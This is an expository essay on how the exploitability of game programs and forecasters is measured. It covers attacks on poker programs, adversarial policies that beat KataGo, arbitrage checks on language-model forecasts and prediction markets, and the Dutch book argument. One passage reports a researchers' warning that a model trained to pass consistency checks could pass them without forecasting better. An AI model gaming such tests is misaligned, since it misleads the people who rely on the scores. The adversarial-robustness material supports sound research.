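At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match between the three best no-limit programs had a margin of less than 24 mbb/g. All three played the solution to a simplified version of the game that merged similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling attacked the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two older programs from the Hyperborean series. They did not test the winner, but expected it to be highly exploitable because its builders had simplified its strategy to fit a limit on disk space.

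The table shows how much the attacker won, in mbb/g, with each set of actions it could choose from. When it could choose its actions only in the last two rounds, it checked or called until then.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also pot-sized bets and all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
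| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Lisý and Bowling are 97.5% confident that every one of these programs has an exploitability above 3,180 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, less than a quarter of what the programs would lose to their worst opponents. Even an attacker that never bet or raised won several hundred mbb/g.

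Most of the loss comes from merging hands. The programs' abstractions almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so an attacker that uses only these bets stays within the game the program solved. Such an attacker still won at least 2,597 mbb/g, because it could tell apart hands that the program treated as the same.

Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition, although the attack won less from Act1. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the match result was too close to be statistically significant and lower bounds can't show for certain which program is more exploitable. But these programs were separated by tens of mbb/g in matches, while the right opponent could have won thousands of mbb/g from either.

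These results weaken the claim that poker programs played well because their worst-case loss was small. The builders of these programs looked for equilibria, and their programs beat most others, but the worst-case loss in the real game was enormous. A defender could object that the programs weren't yet excellent. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that Claudico, a program of this kind, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015. That is a large margin between people, but a small fraction of what the attack won from similar programs. If Claudico's weaknesses were as large as theirs, the professionals exploited only a small part of them.

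### A guarantee that fails outside its own list of bets

Another program in Lisý and Bowling's study distinguishes every hand but includes only four actions: folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. It plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Even so, its strategy filled nearly 2 terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute.

When an opponent bets some other amount, the program has to "translate" the bet into one on its list. Suppose all the community cards have been dealt, the pot holds 10 chips, and the program calls a pot-sized bet half the time. A bluff of 10 chips then breaks even, because it is equally likely to win or lose 10. But if the program treats a bet of 5 chips as pot-sized, it still folds half the time, and a bluff with any hand earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5 chips on average. If the program treats a bet of 40 chips as pot-sized, it calls far too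 often. An opponent with an unbeatable hand then wins ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 chips on average, twice as much as by betting 10.

Lisý and Bowling could also compute a full best response to this program within the four actions, which gives an exact result to compare with the attack's.

| Opponent | Actions allowed | Opponent's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Full best response | the program's own four | +90 |
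| Local best response | fold and call | −424 |
| Local best response | the program's own four | −536 |
| Local best response | fold, call, smallest bet, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, all-in | +1,849 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | +2,403 |

No opponent who keeps to the program's four actions can win more than 90 mbb/g on average. But an opponent who may also use other bet sizes can win at least 2,403 mbb/g, more than three times what the program would lose by folding every hand. The program and the local attack are the same in both cases, so this is close to a controlled experiment on the list of bets. Four unfamiliar sizes were enough to cause most of the loss, and none of them is unusual, since people often bet twice the pot.

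A gentler form of translation, which randomises between nearby sizes on the list, reduced the loss only to 1,981, so a crude rounding rule isn't the main cause of the program's weakness. The program was very well prepared for one class of opponents, but its results against them didn't predict how it would do against opponents just outside that class.

A reasoner whose hypotheses leave out the truth can fail in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin is either fair or has two heads, with equal probability, and trades tickets that pay a dollar if the next toss is heads. If one of these hypotheses is true, a bettor who trades one ticket per toss can expect to win less than a dollar in total, however long the betting continues. But suppose the coin actually lands heads 80% of the time. After the first tails, the forecaster is certain that the coin is fair and prices heads at 50 cents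 forever. A bettor who buys heads then earns an average of 30 cents per toss, with no limit on the total. Like the poker program, the forecaster handles the possibilities it considers well and maps everything else to the nearest one.

The program loses 2,403 mbb/g only against an opponent who knows its strategy and chooses the bets that hurt it most. The coin's bias, however, does not depend on the forecaster's hypotheses, so leaving some hypotheses out will happen to do very little harm.

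The poker program also follows a fixed strategy, however much it loses. A forecaster can compare past forecasts with outcomes, notice that heads comes up more often than predicted, and raise its price. Defensive forecasting and logical induction both do this without needing a correct description of the coin, so the poker result is not direct evidence against them. But it is a reason to ask which traders fall just outside the class they guard against, such as traders that need more than polynomial time.

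The poker program can detect when an opponent's bet isn't on its list, and a better program could then work out a new response. The forecaster with the bent coin has no such signal, because heads and tails are both possible with a fair coin too.

### DeepStack under the same attack

DeepStack, a no-limit program by Moravčík and colleagues, avoids translating bets because it doesn't store a complete strategy. Each time it acts, it solves a smaller game that starts from the actual cards and pot. To keep successive solutions consistent, it tracks the probability of its holding each possible hand, given its actions so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. The new strategy must not let the opponent expect to win more than these amounts. DeepStack usually looks ahead to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

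With every bet size in the lookahead, this method has a guarantee:

exploitability < k₁ × ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of CFR in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore doesn't hold.

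In 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack and lost 486 ± 40 mbb/g after a correction for luck. Eleven of them finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of these by a statistically significant margin. Local best response also lost to DeepStack, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g in four settings, two of which allowed 56 bet sizes.

The attack's loss to DeepStack does not show that DeepStack's exploitability is close to zero. The same attack lost 536 mbb/g to the program with four actions when restricted to that program's bets, although a full best response with those bets wins 90 mbb/g and using other bets wins thousands. A loss of several hundred is therefore compatible with either a small weakness or a very large one. Moravčík and colleagues list DeepStack's lower bound as zero, which is a valid lower bound for any strategy, however exploitable.

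In this test, the older programs lost heavily to unusual bets on the last two rounds but DeepStack did not, so it probably doesn't share that weakness. The test can't rule out other weaknesses that take more than one step of lookahead to find.

In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran the same attack on a program that learned by playing against earlier versions of itself. The attack lost more than 335 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. They accept that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they also call its exploitability low, which the test can't establish.

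Several programs also played 100,000 hands each against Slumbot, the 2018 champion. One that followed rules written by skilled players, without computing an equilibrium, beat Slumbot by 57 mbb/g. Another, which used CFR to solve an abstraction, lost to Slumbot by 20 mbb/g.

### Attackers that learn

Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is a rule of thumb from poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces this rule with learning. If a program's strategy never changes, an attacker can treat the program as part of the environment, so finding the best reply is an ordinary one-player learning problem. The attacker in the paper searches ahead using a neural network, which it trains on the results of its own games. During the search, it samples the program's hidden cards with the correct probabilities, given how the program has played.

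In Leduc hold'em, where the maximum possible winnings are known exactly, the neural attacker won 86% of that maximum against a program that acts at random and 93% against a weak learned program. Timbers and colleagues also tried the attacker on very simple programs in a version of hold'em with four actions. The table shows each attack's winnings as a share of the maximum possible.

| Program attacked | Local best response | Learned best response |
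|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99.1% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

Neither attack is reliably better. Local best response does very well against a program that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct. Against random play that assumption is wrong, and it wins about a third less than it could.

Learned attacks also work in chess and Go, although exploitability is less informative there. A strong chess program that always plays the same way and loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move, since an opponent can beat either every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an attacker needs.

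Timbers and colleagues tested this on their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version, saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions with 100,000 steps or more. Better opponents than these later versions almost certainly existed, since the final program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above its fifth level. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had no successes to learn from. As with local best response, the attacker's failure is little evidence that its target was hard to beat.

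In Go, the attacker beat AlphaZero, a much stronger program, mainly by getting it to end games in positions that the computer scoring rules counted as wins for the attacker. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and counted the same games as wins for AlphaZero. This makes the result less impressive as Go play, but AlphaZero had trained under the computer rules and still predicted with great confidence that it would win.

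### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. Their attacker played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and trained only on its own moves.

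Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When KataGo played without searching ahead, the attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early under computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired version with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, found a real weakness in its play. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's strength depends on its number of visits, roughly how many positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50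 games.

The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones, an advantage that should make a strong player almost certain to win.

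As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited these weaknesses, so three years of public use were poor evidence that it had no serious flaw. KataGo also reached superhuman play without a small worst-case loss, which is evidence against a close link between the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that CFR and related methods might produce programs that are harder to attack, but they did not test this.

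KataGo's failure is closer to a failure of belief than anything in the poker experiments, because KataGo estimates its own chance of winning. In the games it lost, this estimate was typically above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the ring was captured, often only one move earlier. Suppose that in every game against the attacker, a bettor sold a 99-cent ticket that paid a dollar if KataGo won. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, the bettor would keep about 96 cents per game. KataGo's predictions were far better in games against itself, so a bettor who saw only those games would have found little to exploit.

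Unlike an ordinary bettor, who can't make it rain by betting on rain, the attacker makes KataGo's forecast wrong by playing moves that win the game. But bettors can often choose their questions, so one who knows a forecaster's blind spot can bet only on questions within it.

### Defences against one attack after another

After the attack became public, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

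Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence more thoroughly, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go to be a favourable case because programs are far stronger than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a beginner can easily learn to avoid losing a ring.

For their second defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. This tested whether KataGo misjudges large rings because its usual network mainly processes small areas.

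| Program attacked | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
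| After nine rounds of training | same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped newly trained attackers. The "gift" attack, which needed 6% as much computing as KataGo's training, didn't use a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating the board then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The vision transformer also lost, so the original type of network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions it misjudges.

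The defences still helped. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series at reasonable levels of search. The separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, and further training did not improve its results. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

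The original attack on KataGo remains a standard example. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the attack's win rate of more than 97%. It also contrasts learned attacks, which take a lot of computation, with MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an attacker. Researchers still rely on partial tests in no-limit poker too, such as Provost and colleagues' matches between language models and a single near-equilibrium program.

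A similar pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network on the attacker's examples cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and slightly lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. A new attacker then found a different weakness.

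Logical induction avoids part of this problem because its list of traders eventually includes every efficient one, so nobody has to discover them as the Go researchers did. But until the trader that would exploit a particular blind spot is active and has enough influence, the market is much like KataGo after nine rounds. It is well protected against strategies already used against it, but has no guarantee against new ones.

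## Arbitrage tests on real forecasts and prediction markets

Researchers can compute a poker program's exploitability because the rules fix the payoffs and the odds of every deal. Nobody knows the true chance that a party will win an election, so researchers can't calculate how much the best bettor would win on average from an election forecaster. But they can calculate how much a bettor could win for certain from forecasts that contradict each other.

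An arbitrage test is more lenient than the poker test, where the attacker only has to win on average. Researchers can also apply it before the outcomes are known, so they can test forecasts about 2028 today. Most of the recent work tests language models, because they can answer thousands of related questions with no memory of their earlier answers.

### From contradictory answers to a score

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of no rain. A trader can sell the forecaster a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever the weather.

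If prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and make an unlimited amount from even a tiny contradiction. Researchers have to restrict the trader to get a useful number. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the trader to one ticket in total, which can be split between several bets. Under this limit, the trader sells half a ticket on rain and half on no rain, for a certain profit of 5 cents.

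Using the minimax theorem, they show that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. In the example, lowering both forecasts by five points gives 45% and 55%, and no smaller change would work. Since the true probabilities must be consistent, a profit of 5 cents means that at least one forecast is off by at least five points. Forecasts that allow no profit can still be inaccurate.

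Now suppose the forecaster also gives a 55% chance to "rain and strong wind", which requires rain and so can't be more likely than rain. The trader sells half a ticket on "no rain" and half a ticket on "rain and strong wind" for a total of 57.5 cents. At most one pays out, costing the trader 50 cents, so the certain profit rises to 7.5 cents. Adding questions can raise the score but never lower it. Like an attack on a large poker program, a test with a limited set of questions gives only a lower bound on what a trader could win.

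Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, restrict the trader differently, by letting prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are a and b,

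score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With forecasts of 50% and 60%, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and makes one cent whether or not it rains. Paleka and colleagues use one cent as the threshold for failing a check.

The two methods can give different measures of how serious a contradiction is. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation add up to 90%, which is also ten points short of 100%, so Andrews and Sarkar's score is again 5 cents. The logarithmic score rises from 1 cent to 5.7 cents because it penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. In poker, the rules of the game determine what a mistake costs, but here the cost depends on which betting rules the researcher chooses.

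### Whether harder-to-exploit forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They tested six of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another had 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions were about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended.

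The researchers used these questions to generate groups of related questions for ten kinds of check. They compared each forecaster's arbitrage score with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The table shows the correlations between the two scores. A positive correlation means that forecasters who were harder to exploit tended to be more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass.

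| What the check requires | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| "P and Q" fits the forecasts for P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| "P or Q" fits the forecasts for P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
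| P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | no |

A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the rule for "Q if P", for example, because the probability of "P and Q" should equal the probability of P times the probability of "Q if P", and half of 50% is 25%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are the three with the highest correlations. This may be because a forecaster can't pass them just by staying near 50%.

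But a slightly cleverer forecaster could pass all ten without any information about the world. It would treat unrelated questions as independent coin tosses, giving 50% to P, 25% to "P and Q" and 75% to "P or Q", and work out the logic correctly wherever one event implied another. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is consistent but almost certainly wrong.

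The correlations are also partly a result of general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. To check this, Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38 for the two sets of questions, only a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for arbitrage. The analysis also leaves out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, so it provides little evidence about very poor ones.

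Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship among 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model received 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping events, such as a small rise or any fall on the next trading day. The researchers asked each question in a separate session and repeated the exercise for 100 stock-date pairs.

The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per ticket against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by profit gave a similar order to ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models with similar accuracy differed up to a hundredfold in exploitability. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

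A model's arbitrage score also depends on how the researcher asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, the certain profit almost disappeared. The profit rose when the prompt included a news headline about the company, or even a mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of them were identical in all five runs. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two consistency checks, but a model can do well on a few checks and still contradict itself elsewhere.

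### Whether removing contradictions improves accuracy

These correlations compare different forecasters, so they can't show whether making one forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. However, correcting an inconsistency can guarantee a small improvement. Changing the forecasts of 50% for rain and 60% for no rain to 45% and 55% reduces the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if it rains, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't.

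However, this guarantee covers only the two forecasts together. If it rains, the squared error on the rain question rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, while the error on the "no rain" question falls by slightly more. Someone who only wants to know the chance of rain may get a worse forecast.

Paleka and colleagues tested such corrections on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their program prompts the model with related questions, finds the consistent prices that a trader would choose, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. It can then repeat this procedure on its own corrected forecasts. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

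| Contradictions corrected | Average arbitrage score, all ten checks (cents) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.185 |
| Between P and not-P | 4.6 | 0.201 |
| Between two wordings of P | 2.6 | 0.175 |
| Both of the above | 3.1 | 0.202 |
| Between P and its average over Q and not-Q | 1.7 | 0.173 |

Correcting contradictions between P and not-P cut the arbitrage score on that check from 3.6 cents to 0.4. But the forecasts became less accurate and easier to exploit overall, possibly because the model was worse at answering negated questions and the corrections spread those errors to its answers to the original questions. Two of the other corrections improved accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the benefit was not reliable. They warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

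Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, they trained a smaller language model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. They tested this on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among forecasts that should add up to 100% |
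|---|---|---|
| Trained model, with reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction that the test could detect, but one improved accuracy and the other made it worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions. When the trained model was not given the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning can help identify which one. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so consistency alone does not explain the improvement.

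Some evidence suggests that accuracy improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The model's arbitrage scores on Paleka and colleagues' checks improved, although the training did not target consistency. This is mathematically expected, because if every forecast is within five points of the true probability, no trader can make a certain profit of more than 5 cents per ticket. But forecasts that allow no arbitrage can still be completely wrong.

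An arbitrage score is therefore most useful for comparing forecasters before outcomes are known, as long as nobody has adjusted the forecasters to pass the test. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 checks on events up to 2028 for this purpose.

### Arbitrage with real money

Unlike the language models in these experiments, traders on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, risk money. They buy and sell YES and NO tickets that pay a dollar if correct. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) examines markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. It looks for three types of mispricing and estimates how much traders made from each.

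| Type of mispricing | Example | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same outcome | YES costs 55 cents and NO costs 40, so both together cost 95 cents and pay $1 | $10.6 million |
| All the outcomes of one event | YES tickets on the only three candidates cost 40, 30 and 25 cents | $29.0 million |
| Related markets | a party's chance of winning differs from its total chance across all winning margins | $0.1 million |

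The total was about $40 million. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 trades, and the top ten accounts together made about a fifth of the total.

Not all of this was certain profit. A trader has to buy the tickets one at a time, and the price of the second can change before they buy it. Saguillo and colleagues also count purchases up to about an hour apart as a single arbitrage. Suppose a trader buys YES for 40 cents, good news arrives, and half an hour later the trader buys NO for 45 cents. The pair is sure to earn 15 cents, but the prices of YES and NO may have added up to a dollar the whole time. The trader took a risk on the first ticket and was either lucky or well informed.

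Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and fees would have made small price differences unprofitable. Out of 46,360 pairs of election markets, Saguillo and colleagues found only 13 with the strict logical relationship they were looking for, and evidence that traders had profited from five of them. Most of these opportunities appeared when few people were trading, which limited the maximum profit to an average of around $100.

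Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) report a much lower figure, $1.12 million, in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*. Their data cover events listed up to the end of 2025, but they count only arbitrage among several outcomes of one event. Saguillo and colleagues estimated $29.0 million for that kind of arbitrage in a single year. Nearly all of the lower figure comes from trades in which a trader bought a set of tickets and converted them into cash and other tickets within about ten seconds. Neither estimate refutes the other, because they measure different things, and the total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage.

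Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. One NO ticket on A and one on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, which is the same as $1 plus a YES ticket on C. Polymarket lets traders swap the two NO tickets for the dollar and the YES ticket immediately. If the NO tickets cost 60 and 65 cents and a YES ticket on C sells for 30 cents, the trader spends $1.25, receives $1.30 and can use the money again without waiting for the result.

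Polymarket offers no conversion in the other direction. If YES tickets on all three candidates cost 95 cents in total, the trader has to buy them and wait for the result. A profit of 5 cents after a year is a return of about 5%, which may be no better than leaving the money in a bank. In a sample of trading from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found that mispricing was much less common where traders could use the conversion. Contradictory prices can survive because exploiting them takes too long to be worthwhile.

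These profits measure how far prices contradicted each other or changed within an hour, but not how far they were from the truth. They also came from the people on the other side of the trades, so they aren't losses caused by a single forecaster's beliefs.

### Certain profit today and profit over time

A forecaster can lose money because today's prices contradict each other, or because a trading rule that takes risks each day profits from its prices in the long run. Logical induction is mainly designed to prevent the second kind of loss. A forecaster can have either weakness without the other.

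Suppose it rains on 80% of days, at random, and each day a trader can buy or sell one ticket on rain and one on no rain. The table compares two forecasters who never change their forecasts.

| Forecast for rain | Forecast for no rain | Trader's largest certain profit per day | Trader's largest average profit per day | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 60 cents | 0.25 |
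| 80% | 22% | 2 cents | 2 cents | 0.16 |

The first forecaster passes every check on these two questions but loses an average of 60 cents a day to a trader who buys rain and sells no rain. The second contradicts itself every day and is certain to lose 2 cents a day. But its rain forecasts are much more accurate, it loses far less over time, and it is the better guide for planning a picnic.

A logical inductor must avoid both weaknesses in the long run, but over a short period a test for contradictions can rank the two forecasters in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes consistency as an important part of reasoning but measures it separately from Brier score and average return.

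Testing whether a trader could profit from forecasts over time usually requires waiting for outcomes, but checking for predictable changes in the forecasts is a partial alternative. If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today but will say 50% tomorrow on average, a trader can buy a $1 contract on the event now, sell it tomorrow and make an average of 10 cents. Forecasts with no predictable change of this kind have the martingale property. Andrews describes a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models' predictions violated a version of this property and that further training reduced the violations.

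Paleka and colleagues use a similar check, which compares a forecaster's probability for P with the average of its probabilities for P given Q and P given not-Q, weighted by how likely Q and not-Q are. Because all these forecasts are made at the same time, the check can't test whether the forecaster will revise its probability for P to match its conditional forecast once it learns whether Q is true.

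A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day also passes the martingale test, because the forecasts never change. Where it rains on 80% of days, a trader can profit from that forecaster only by holding tickets until the weather is known.

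## Whether a possible betting loss shows that a belief is bad

A poker player who loses chips has failed at the aim of the game, whereas a lost bet matters to a forecaster mainly as a sign that the forecasts are flawed. Philosophers have argued for about a century over how good a sign it is. Those who think it is a good one usually cite the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and to Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s.

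### The premises of the Dutch book argument

Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the argument in four premises:

1. A person's degrees of belief match the person's betting prices.
2. If those prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
3. If such a set of bets exists, a bookmaker could inflict a certain loss on the person.
4. Anyone open to such a loss is irrational.

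If all four are true, beliefs that break the laws of probability are irrational. Philosophers call beliefs that obey these laws coherent.

The second premise is a mathematical theorem. Hájek points out that the argument also needs the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices are coherent. Otherwise coherent people might be just as exposed to a sure loss as incoherent people. He notes that people who break the laws of probability will eventually die, which is no reason to obey those laws, because people who obey them die too. Kemeny and Lehman each proved the converse in 1955.

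Poker has close counterparts to both theorems, since any flawed strategy loses money to a best response and the minimax theorem guarantees that a strategy without flaws exists. Poker also nearly satisfies the third premise, because players have to post the blinds and their opponents want their chips.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* describes two artificial betting situations. In a forced one, a person has to post prices, and an opponent chooses the side and size of each bet. In a competitive one, both sides try to win as much as they can. If the betting is both forced and competitive and the opponent plays well, incoherent prices lead to bankruptcy, so it is prudent to post coherent ones. But it doesn't follow that the person's beliefs have to match the posted prices.

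### Prices that differ from beliefs

Suppose someone knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, is 70% confident that it is provable, and has to post a price p against an opponent who knows the answer. If the statement is true, the opponent buys a ticket and the person loses 1 − p dollars. If it is false, the opponent sells one and the person loses p. By the person's own lights,

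expected loss = 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p

The person expects to lose 42 cents at the honest price of 70 cents, but only 30 cents at a price of one dollar. Against a strong enough opponent, they therefore have a reason to post a price that overstates their confidence, even though 70 per cent is still the belief that fits the evidence. The encyclopedia gives a similar case as an argument that the best price and the most reasonable belief can differ.

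In poker, good play includes bets that don't match the player's beliefs. At equilibrium in Kuhn's game, the second player sometimes bets with the jack, knowing that it can't win a showdown. An opponent who could infer a player's beliefs from their bets would win a great deal. Keeping the worst-case loss small in poker therefore depends on breaking the link between bets and beliefs stated in the first premise.

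A person's betting prices can also fail to match their beliefs for more ordinary reasons. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Most Dutch books combine several bets, so they rely on the assumption that bets acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

Hájek gives another example, adapted from Howson. You may think that even if the CIA were spying on you, you would be unlikely ever to know. But you would pay a high price for a ticket that pays out if you know about the spying and is refunded if it turns out there was none. The ticket can be settled only after somebody has established whether the CIA was spying, and if it was, you will almost certainly know by then.

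Logical induction assumes these difficulties away. Its prices are the reasoner's beliefs by definition, and the market has no bus to catch.

### When there is no bookmaker

Outside a poker room, people can refuse to bet, and most never meet a bookmaker who knows their beliefs. Hájek compares the Dutch book argument to a warning that anyone who goes to Venice might die a painful death there. People who stay away avoid that possibility, but that is hardly a reason to stay away.

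A bookmaker would also have to find the right bets, which can be very hard. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives an example. Suppose someone sells tickets on n statements for a dollar each, and each ticket pays n + 1 dollars if its statement is true. A buyer who takes them all spends n dollars and collects at least n + 1 if any statement is true, so the profit is certain exactly when the statements cover every possibility. If each statement has a form like "p and r but not q", nobody knows a method of checking this that is always fast. Checking every combination of 100 simple claims would mean going through 2^100 cases. This difficulty supports Garrabrant and colleagues' decision to count only traders that can compute their orders efficiently.

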